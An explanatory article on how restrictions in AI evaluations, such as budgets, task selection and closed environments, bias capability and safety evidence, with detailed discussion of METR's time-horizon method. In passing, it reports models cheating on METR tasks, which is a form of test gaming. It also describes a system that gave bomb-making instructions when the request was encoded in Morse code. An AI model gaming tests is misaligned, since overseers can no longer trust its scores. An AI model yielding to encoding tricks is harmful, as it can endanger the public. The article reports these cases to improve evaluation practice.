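# How restricted test conditions shape the evidence on AI capabilities and safety

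## How restrictions on testing leave gaps in the evidence

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI system a set of tasks or situations under stated conditions and score what it does. These may be exam questions, programming jobs, requests for dangerous information, or a simulated office where the system can send messages and run programs. Developers use the scores when deciding whether to release a system. Governments and customers use them to judge what it could do after release.

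Nearly every evaluation restricts the tasks, computing, time, access, users or permitted actions. For example, a laboratory may cap the tokens (the units of text that a language model reads or writes) that a system can use in one attempt, a company may let only a few outside groups test its product, and engineers may disconnect the test computers from the internet. They often have good reasons, such as cost, secrecy or the safety of people outside the test. But each restriction also prevents testers from getting some results, and someone who reads only the final score cannot tell which results are missing.

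### Capability and propensity

The evidence a restriction hides depends on what the evaluator wanted to learn. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". The paper distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (successfully displaying it). Evaluators observe only performance. If they stop a system halfway through a proof, they don't see a complete proof, even though the system may have had the competence to finish it.

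A propensity is something a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased about gender or age. The bias makes it assign people badly, and more skill would not fix this, because the system already finds the best allocation when gender and age play no part.

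Measuring capabilities and measuring propensities also require different mathematics. A standard model from psychological testing gives the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Under this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that its peak reaches 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only if θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their test items offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless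 system fails by choosing the third option, and an overcautious one fails by choosing the first.

The researchers wrote easy questions to keep skill from affecting the measurement. They found that capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

Safety assessments need to measure both capabilities and propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for tests of dangerous capabilities to find the hazards, and tests of propensities to estimate how likely the system is to use those capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the EU's code of practice for AI as one source of the demand for propensity measurement. The distinction matters when evidence is missing because a zero score can mean that the system could not do the task, that it tended to refuse, or that a restriction stopped it.

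### Censoring, truncation and selection

Statisticians had to deal with incomplete records long before AI, and they distinguish several ways in which a record can fall short.

A result is censored when we know only that it lies beyond the point where observation stopped. If a bathroom scale only goes up to 140 kg, a reading of 140 means that the person weighs 140 kg or more. Maintenance engineers get censored data when they replace a part before it breaks. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* explains that the record still contains valid information, because the part is known to have lasted until then. In an AI evaluation, a run gives a censored result if it exhausts its budget (the tokens, time, turns or money allowed for one attempt) after two hours. The system needed more than two hours, if it would have finished at all, so two hours is a lower bound on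 the time required.

Truncation removes cases from the data and leaves no count of them. A school register, for example, does not list children who are too young to enrol. The maintenance review describes a fleet of power transformers that engineers have monitored since 1980. Transformers that failed before then are missing, so the old units in the data are the durable ones, and an analyst who overlooks this will overestimate how long transformers last. Someone compiling a set of test tasks truncates it in the same way if they discard every task that proved awkward to run and keep no list of what they discarded.

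Selection is the wider term for any process that determines which tasks, runs, users or results enter the record. Opinion polls are a familiar example. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that recent election polls in the United States commonly have response rates below 2%. Pollsters learn how the respondents intend to vote, but not how the more than 98% who didn't respond do, and those people may vote differently.

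### When missing results can be ignored

Whether gaps in the evidence do damage depends on why the results are missing. The usual classification, which goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, has three classes. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains them with medical records.

Blood pressure readings are "missing completely at random" if the patients without a reading are a random subset of all patients. The recorded readings then have the same distribution as the missing ones. Similarly, if a power failure wipes out a random fifth of an evaluator's runs, the sample is smaller but its average is still unbiased.

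In practice, doctors measure older and sicker patients more often, so the average of the recorded blood pressures is too high. The missing readings can still be "missing at random" if recorded facts, such as age and heart disease, account for the whole difference. Young people with no heart disease would then have similar blood pressures whether or not they had a reading, and an analyst could correct the average group by group. Similarly, an AI laboratory might skip many long tasks but record the length of every task. If the four-hour tasks it skips resemble the four-hour tasks it tests, correcting for length is enough.

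Missing values are harder to handle for body mass index, because a doctor can see that a patient is overweight and is more likely to weigh that patient as a result. Whether the value is recorded then depends on the value itself, even among patients who are otherwise alike. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". A budget has the same effect on completion times, because if two tasks have the same description, the budget cuts short the one on which the system is slower.

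*Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* calls the first two mechanisms "ignorable", given a mild further assumption, meaning that standard methods can give accurate estimates without a model of why the data are missing. Simply averaging the remaining data may still be misleading. Under the third mechanism, the analyst has to model the process that removed the data, and each study needs its own model.

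An evaluator cannot tell from the data which case applies. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call "missing at random" a fundamentally untestable assumption, because testing it would require the missing values. The evaluator has to argue for it from knowledge of how the gaps arose.

### Bail and the problem of selective labels

The argument is hardest to make when the person who controls access also has a view about the likely outcome. Researchers have studied this most closely in bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge must base the decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In New York, the judge predicts only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court.

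In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to make this prediction from the records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and compared it with the judges. The algorithm could produce a prediction for every defendant, but outcomes existed only for those whom judges had released, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

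In the selective labels problem, outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision allowed to go ahead. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the name to Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). D'Amour encountered the problem as a student, when he advised a company that made small loans. If the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. If the software would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment to look up. Such evidence can show whether a stricter rule would have done better, but it is much less useful for judging a more lenient one.

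The New York figures illustrate the size of the gap. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear, which comes to 11.2% of all defendants. The other 26.4% stayed in jail. Had judges released everyone, the overall rate of failure to appear would have been between 11.2%, if every jailed defendant had come to court, and 37.6%, if none had. This range is widest for the groups that judges detain most often. Among the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those failed to appear. Had judges released that whole group, the rate would have been between 27% and 79%.

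Filling the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records may be wrong, because judges also see things that are not in the file, such as demeanour and clothing. If judges read these signs well, the people they jail are riskier than the file suggests, and the data are missing not at random. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the unrecorded factors mostly added noise to the judges' decisions, and concluded that the resulting bias was probably small. They could check this partly because courts assign cases to stricter and more lenient judges more or less by chance. Most evaluations have no such near-random assignment, though evaluators can sometimes arrange a substitute.

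A missing outcome can also be mistaken for an observed one. A jailed defendant appears in court because the jail brings him there. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that this appearance results from the detention and doesn't show whether he would have come on his own. Counting it as good behaviour would make detained defendants look more reliable than released ones.

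The meaning of "censored" varies. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes, and *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) treats "censored feedback" as another name for selective labelling. In the narrower sense of the bathroom scale example, a jailed defendant's outcome is missing rather than censored, because there is no reading that it must exceed.

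### What 54 successes in 60 tests can establish

The same reasoning applies to a test score. Suppose 100 tasks matter to a decision, but restrictions allow evaluators to run only 60 of them. If the system succeeds at 54, the report gives a success rate of 90%.

Suppose a system is tested on 60 of 100 tasks and passes 90% of them. If q is the success rate it would have had on the other 40, its rate over all 100 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4q, or 0.54 + 0.4q. The results don't restrict q, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 54%, if the system would have failed all 40 tasks, to 94%, if it would have passed them all. This range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the tasks were not run. If a rule required extra precautions once a system could do 80% of the tasks, these results would not show whether it applied, even though the reported 90% is above the threshold.

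The usual margin of error does not cover this gap. For 54 successes in 60 tasks, it is roughly 8 points either way, which covers only chance variation if the 60 tasks are a random sample. A larger test does not help if the same rule picks the tasks. With 540 successes on 600 tested tasks out of 1,000, the success rate across all 1,000 could still be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Dominitz and Manski point out that, in general, collecting more data in the same way cannot solve a missing-data problem. Solving it requires either a different kind of data or an assumption about the unobserved cases.

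Assumptions narrow the range. If the untested tasks are missing completely at random, 90% is a fair estimate for all 100. If the evaluator assumes only that q, the success rate on the untested tasks, is within 20 points of 90%, then q lies between 70% and 100%, and the overall rate between 82% and 94%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) discusses this approach, called partial identification, in which the analyst combines the data with credible assumptions and reports the resulting range. Manski says many researchers dislike it and keep to single figures that may rest on fragile foundations. Narrowing the range takes stronger assumptions, and these make the conclusion less credible, which Dominitz and Manski cite as the law of decreasing credibility. The 20-point limit in the example therefore needs a justification from outside the test results.

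### Why the bias has no fixed direction

Restricted tests can make a model look better or worse than it is, so a reader cannot treat every score as a minimum or every score as a maximum. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) showed this in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* with a simulation of 10,000 artificial cases, in which they knew every outcome and could hide some of them. They used the same model throughout, with a true sensitivity of 0.75, meaning that it flagged three quarters of the cases it should have flagged. When they hid cases completely at random, the measured sensitivity stayed at 0.75. It fell to 0.63 when hard cases were more likely to remain visible, and rose to 0.85 when easy cases were more likely to remain visible.

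They then simulated a hospital tool that advises doctors not to order a laboratory test if its result is predictable. If doctors follow the advice, they order only the tests whose results are hard to predict, so the tool can be checked only on those. On those tests, a standard measure of accuracy was up to 20% below the tool's actual performance. A hospital that trusted this figure might withdraw a tool that was working as intended.

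In AI evaluations, a tight budget usually lowers the measured capability. A run that stops before the system has finished is often recorded as a failure, and some of these runs would have succeeded with more time. The range worked out above treated the six recorded failures as real failures. If the budget cut all six runs short, the true upper limit is 100%, not 94%.

Testing only tidy tasks can instead overstate what a system can do. Evaluators like tasks with complete instructions and an answer that a program can check, because they are easy to run and score. Real work often has neither. If the 60 tested tasks were the tidy ones, and the system could complete only 10 of the 40 untidy ones, its overall success rate would be 64%, compared with 90% on the tested tasks.

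A closed test environment can make a system look safer than it is. If the test computers have no connection to the internet, the system cannot attack a website from them, so the absence of attacks doesn't show that it would refrain if it had access. The tests may also leave out the situation that triggers a harmful behaviour. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. It judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

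Tests usually have several restrictions at once. If a test uses tidy tasks under a tight budget, the tasks bias the score upward and the budget biases it downward. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel, and an evaluator who does not know the size of each cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low.

### The inventory of restrictions

An evaluator therefore begins by listing the restrictions, before trying to correct for them. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a similar record, an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators justify and report their choices, beginning with what a higher score is supposed to mean and how the tasks relate to underlying skills. The inventory of restrictions starts with the same answers, because an evaluator cannot count the missing tasks without first saying which tasks are relevant.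 It then covers the following.

| Item | What to write down | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All tasks relevant to the decision, those tested, and the reason for each omission | Results on the untested tasks |
| Budget | Tokens, time, turns and money per attempt, and how many runs reached the limit | Whatever the system would have done after the limit |
| Version of the system | The exact model, its tools, and which safeguards (trained refusals, filters and account rules) were on | The behaviour of other versions, including the one on sale |
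| Testers or users | Who had access, and how they came to have it | What other people would have tried |
| Permitted actions | What the system could reach and change, and what the environment blocked | Actions for which it had no opportunity |
| Published results | How many runs took place and how many appear in the report | Runs that stayed private |

For each row, the evaluator also records who made the decision and what that person knew at the time. The bail case shows why this matters. If the 60 tasks were drawn at random, the results for the other 40 are missing completely at random. If the developer picked the 60 after seeing trial runs, the choice may depend on the outcomes themselves, and the evaluator should keep the full range from 54% to 94% until there is evidence to narrow it. The same concern applies when a company reads its results before deciding which to publish. A budget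 fixed months in advance by someone who had never seen the system is less suspect, but it still cuts off slow runs while letting quick ones finish.

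## Checking whether the tasks are long and varied enough

After listing the tasks in a test, an evaluator needs to check whether they were hard enough for the system and covered the relevant kinds of work. If a system solves nearly all of them, the test shows only that its ability is above their level. A score from tasks of only one kind may not apply to other work. Both problems affect the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress introduced in March 2025 by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

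A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the system works for two hours.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 task set, introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check.

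To find out how long a task takes people, METR times paid professionals as they do it. It leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. For some tasks, METR has no usable timing and relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

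METR then gives the AI system several attempts at each task, usually six or eight, within a limit on tokens and time. A low limit can shorten the measured horizon. Reviewers check the attempts for cheating. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline separately for each system. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions from March 2026, METR gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

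σ(β(log h − log t))

where h is the 50% horizon, β is the slope, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the model from psychological testing. The odds of success, meaning the number of passes for each fail, are then (h/t)^β. When t equals h the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. A larger β makes the success rate fall more steeply as tasks get longer. METR's software looks for the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones, so that 20 variants of one problem don't dominate the result.

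To find the task length that the system completes with probability p, METR sets the odds to p/(1 − p) and solves for t:

t_p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 4 hours if β = 1, but only about 1.6 hours if β = 0.6. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can thus differ greatly in the length of tasks they complete reliably. The lower slope is realistic, because METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model are about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope near 0.6.

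METR also reports a confidence interval. It draws random samples from its own task families, tasks and attempts, repeats the fit on each sample, and gives the range that contains 95% of the results.

### When a system solves nearly all the long tasks

The 50% horizon is the task length at which a system is equally likely to pass or fail, so METR can locate it only if the system fails a fair number of the longer tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours, the slope is 1, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only the attempts at those tasks count. A system that passes 8 of 10 attempts has odds of 4 to 1, so its 50% horizon is 4 × 16 = 64 hours. One more pass raises the odds to 9 to 1 and the horizon to 144 hours. If the system passes all ten, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so the calculation has no finite answer. With a slope of 0.6, the horizons for 8 and 9 passes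 would be 161 and 623 hours.

Nobody in this example tested the system on a 64-hour or 623-hour task. The results show that it usually succeeds at 16 hours, so its horizon is a censored result, like the reading of 140 on the bathroom scale.

METR reached this point in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. When METR added the model to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Despite the words "at least", the interval extends well below 16 hours, so 8.5 hours is a better starting point for anyone who needs a cautious lower bound.

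The scoring of a few attempts mattered even more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the system had cheated. Counting such an attempt as a fail lowers the horizon, and counting it as a pass raises it. As the example above shows, a few changed scores can greatly alter an estimate near the top of the range. The 71-hour and 270-hour figures are also far beyond the longest task in the set, so they depend on the shape of the curve where METR has no results.

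Other task sets have the same problem. The *Think Fast* set measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. When its developers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it, the model solved almost every task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* therefore gives a rough range of 8 minutes to 1 hour for the 50% horizon, with the true value probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

An evaluator can detect a ceiling by listing the success rate and the number of tasks in each band of task length. If the system passes well over half of the attempts in the longest band, the 50% horizon lies beyond the tested range, and the reported figure for it is an extrapolation.

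The confidence interval also helps show whether the tasks are long enough, because its upper end moves further above the estimate as a system nears the ceiling. METR estimated 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, roughly a factor of two each way. It estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate. The task set used for that estimate had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR raised that number to 31, and the upper end for the same model fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

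### How far the analysis can move the result

Statistical choices matter more near the ceiling of a task suite because there are fewer results to offset a bad choice. For example, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep slopes until March 2026, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. The penalty had a small or negative effect on the 50% horizon for weaker systems, but raised it for the strongest. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

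The March analysis then covered other reasonable choices. Its main example was Claude Opus 4.6, because it had the longest horizon at the time. In the table below, the figure for a shared slope is derived from METR's percentages, and the other figures are METR's own.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
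| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because it gives the model a better record than it really had, yet the model's 50% horizon gets shorter. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. Such failures are nearly impossible for a strong system under the standard curve, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve falls more slowly at the long end, where few results constrain it, and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the easy failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon drops by about three hours while the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

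The correction for errors in human times addresses a different bias. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks it lists as longest, so a system that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. It considers the result very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

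Some of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving these out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of this drop came from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and the previous model, Opus 4.5, never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

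Most of these variants stay within METR's interval, and METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. But the interval for the standard fit reflects only variation between tasks and attempts, and for Opus 4.6, every alternative in the table lowers the estimate. An evaluator should also repeat the fit under several defensible assumptions and publish the spread of estimates.

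At least one correction would raise METR's time horizon estimates. When someone gives up on a task after six hours, the timing is censored, meaning that finishing would have taken them longer than six hours. METR drops such attempts, which can make a task look too short. The forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that including these attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length.

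The growth trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. If human times are wrong by the same factor for every task, all the horizons change by that factor and their growth rate stays the same. An error that mainly affects long tasks could still distort the trend. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data.

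### Tasks that cover only one kind of work

A longer set of software tasks would still cover only software. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a system operates a computer by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceive images poorly. At that ratio, a system with a four-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 2.4 to 6 minutes on visual computer use. METR reports these results in a note on the limits of the measure, where it also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

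Automatic scoring favours tidy tasks, which narrows the range further, even within computer science, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR itself found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. Developers also train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so a test made of such tasks may be more like the training than like a job.

The choice of tasks can also make a model look weaker than it is. METR says that, like most people who build such tests, it mostly creates tasks that current models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two. If designers drop the tasks a model already finds easy, it will do worse on the remaining tasks than on ordinary work of the same length.

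Developers' records of their own work give some evidence on what such test sets leave out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success varied more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. These kinds of task may also differ in length, so the figures don't isolate the effect of kind. But a single average would still mislead someone who planned to use the agents only for writing serving code.

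These success rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart at 4 hours, and a system with that horizon should pass more than 80% of attempts at two-to-four-hour tasks. The comparison is loose, however, because OpenAI used its own models and its own estimates of human time. METR's timings come from people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project would be faster, so a job that METR counts as four hours might count as one hour inside a company. OpenAI's researchers also choose which jobs to give an agent, so the company's records have their own selection effect.

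Naam tries to measure the gap. He calculates 80% horizons on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. He derived those estimates from a general index of AI capability and its past relationship with METR's horizons, so the comparison is not between two direct measurements. He also notes that specialists may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A tenfold difference would explain much of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four.

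To check whether the tasks are too narrow, an evaluator should report results separately for each kind of work that matters to the decision, and state how many tasks each result is based on. A separate horizon for each kind of work makes sense only where longer tasks are harder for the system. METR found little relationship between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how often models succeed at them, and OpenAI found none between the price of freelance programming jobs and its models' success at them. In fields like these, a success rate for each type of task is more informative than a horizon.

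### Comparing automatic scores with human judgement

A second scoring method can show whether automatic scoring is too generous. Automatic tests of a program usually check whether it produces the right output. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR compared automatic scoring with what it calls holistic scoring, which judges the work as a whole, and found that AI systems scored substantially lower under the holistic method.

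Human review of every attempt is too expensive, but a sample may be enough. Suppose a system passes the automatic tests on 80 of 100 programming tasks, and maintainers review a random 20 of the passing solutions and would accept 10. The estimate of usable solutions then falls from 80 to about 40. The reviewers should also check some solutions that failed, because automatic tests can reject correct work, and some human solutions, without knowing who wrote them. If maintainers would accept only 80% of the human solutions that pass the tests, the AI system's 50% should be compared with 80%, not 100%.

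Some work has no automatic test. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, some of the capabilities METR measured kept growing exponentially. An evaluator who tested only tasks with checkable answers would have seen this growth but missed the models' weakness in judgement.

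Human reviewers can also score badly, because they disagree with each other and may apply a standard that a competent colleague would fail. If the two methods give different results, the evaluator should publish both and explain what counts as success under each.

### What a 50% success bar leaves out

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI progress, objects that a 50% success threshold hides unreliability. A company would not use a system for payroll if it made mistakes every other month, no matter how long the task would take a person.

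In its note on limitations, METR acknowledges that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean that people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter than the 50% ones but have grown at a very similar rate, so the finding of rapid growth does not depend on the 50% threshold.

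The 80% horizon is weaker evidence than it appears because METR derives both it and the 50% horizon from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, h and β. If a system improves at very long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the system has become no worse at short tasks.

METR could publish a 99% horizon instead, but calculating one from the 50% horizon would be little more than guessing the shape of the curve. For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes if β = 1 and about 27 seconds if β = 0.6. METR estimates that a real measurement would require around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of length. That number is plausible because a system that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so even a perfect result would only just rule out a lower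 success rate. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of them had broken scoring, no system could get above 98%, and METR would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

The distribution of failures also matters. A 50% success rate could mean that the system has a 50% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never the rest. METR's results lie in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

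This helps a user who can tell in advance which tasks the system will handle, or who can check its output easily. Other users gain little from trying again, because a system that fails a task once will often fail it every time. Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the 50% horizon as the length of job that one can safely delegate, but a weaker reason to reject it as a measure of growth. To inform decisions about delegation, the evaluator should test many examples of the particular job and report how often the system failed.

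### Adding longer tasks or reporting a lower bound

When a system reaches the ceiling, the evaluator can build longer tasks or report only that the horizon exceeds some value. Longer tasks are expensive, mainly because people have to be timed doing them. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. At that rate, 20 tasks of 40 hours each would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some attempts would fail and yield no usable time. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

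Adding tasks also changes what the horizon measures. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed the shift mainly to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs, and thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Evaluators who extend a task set should therefore also run some older models on the new tasks, so that readers can tell whether a longer horizon reflects a better system or an easier test.

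One curve may also not fit both old and new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results and compared it with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly increased with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than the current ones will follow the same line, and recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever someone adds tasks to the set.

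It is less clear what a task should be when it takes weeks or months. Most projects of that length involve colleagues and feedback from a manager, while METR's tasks are self-contained. A designer has to decide how much help the system may receive, and that decision would affect the measured time horizon.

METR has nevertheless moved towards longer and more open-ended work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In September, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release with just five tasks over ten business days. One was a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and a few demanding tasks may be more direct evidence of that than a precise time horizon. But five tasks cannot represent many kinds of work. According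 to Newsroom America, the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

Whether longer tasks are worth the cost depends on the decision they would inform. Suppose a company has promised extra precautions once a model's 50% horizon on software tasks reaches 4 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, the bottom of METR's interval was 8.5 hours. If correcting for errors in human times lowered that by 36%, as it did the estimate for Opus 4.6, it would still be 5.4 hours. The company would have to take the precautions, and longer tasks wouldn't change that. If the threshold were 40 hours, the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours wouldn't show whether the model had reached it. The company would then have to pay for tasks of that length or decide without knowing.

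## Telling a run cut short from a task failed

Long tasks are of little use if the system doesn't have the budget to finish them. A run that exhausts its budget usually counts as a failure, whether the system was unable to do the task or was only a few minutes from finishing. An evaluator can often tell these cases apart by noting how each run ended and repeating some with a larger budget.

### Ten runs with a score of 30%

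Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a set of programming tasks, with a cap of 2 million tokens per attempt. Three attempts succeed, two end in a wrong answer, and five reach the cap while the system is still working. The usual score is 30%.

Without the cap, the system might have failed all five unfinished attempts, which would leave the success rate at 30%, or completed all five, which would raise it to 80%. The two wrong answers count as failures either way, because the system submitted them before the budget ran out.

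An evaluator who drops the five unfinished runs gets 3 out of 5, or 60%. That is within the range of 30% to 80%, but the results support it no better than 35% or 75%. It would be right only if the unfinished runs would have succeeded as often as the finished ones. However, runs that reach a cap are often on harder tasks. The range also describes only these ten runs, and a different ten would give somewhat different numbers.

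The 30% figure is correct for some purposes. For example, it tells a customer whose software always stops at 2 million tokens how often the system will succeed within that limit. An official who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with the system needs the success rate at a much larger budget.

### Recording how each run ended

A run often ends because of something in the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, returns their results and determines when the run stops. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, also manages the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An evaluator should record one of the following endings for every run.

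| How the run ended | How to count it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Success, with the tokens and time it took | Nothing |
| Wrong answer or malformed output | Failure | Check a sample for scoring errors |
| Budget exhausted | Success if the unfinished work passes, otherwise censored | Continue the run or repeat it with a larger budget |
| Context window full | Failure of this model with this scaffold, but censored for the model in general | Repeat with a scaffold that summarises earlier work |
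| Broken infrastructure | No result | Repair the fault, rerun, and report how often it happened |
| Stopped early because it looked hopeless | Unknown | Let a random sample of such runs continue |

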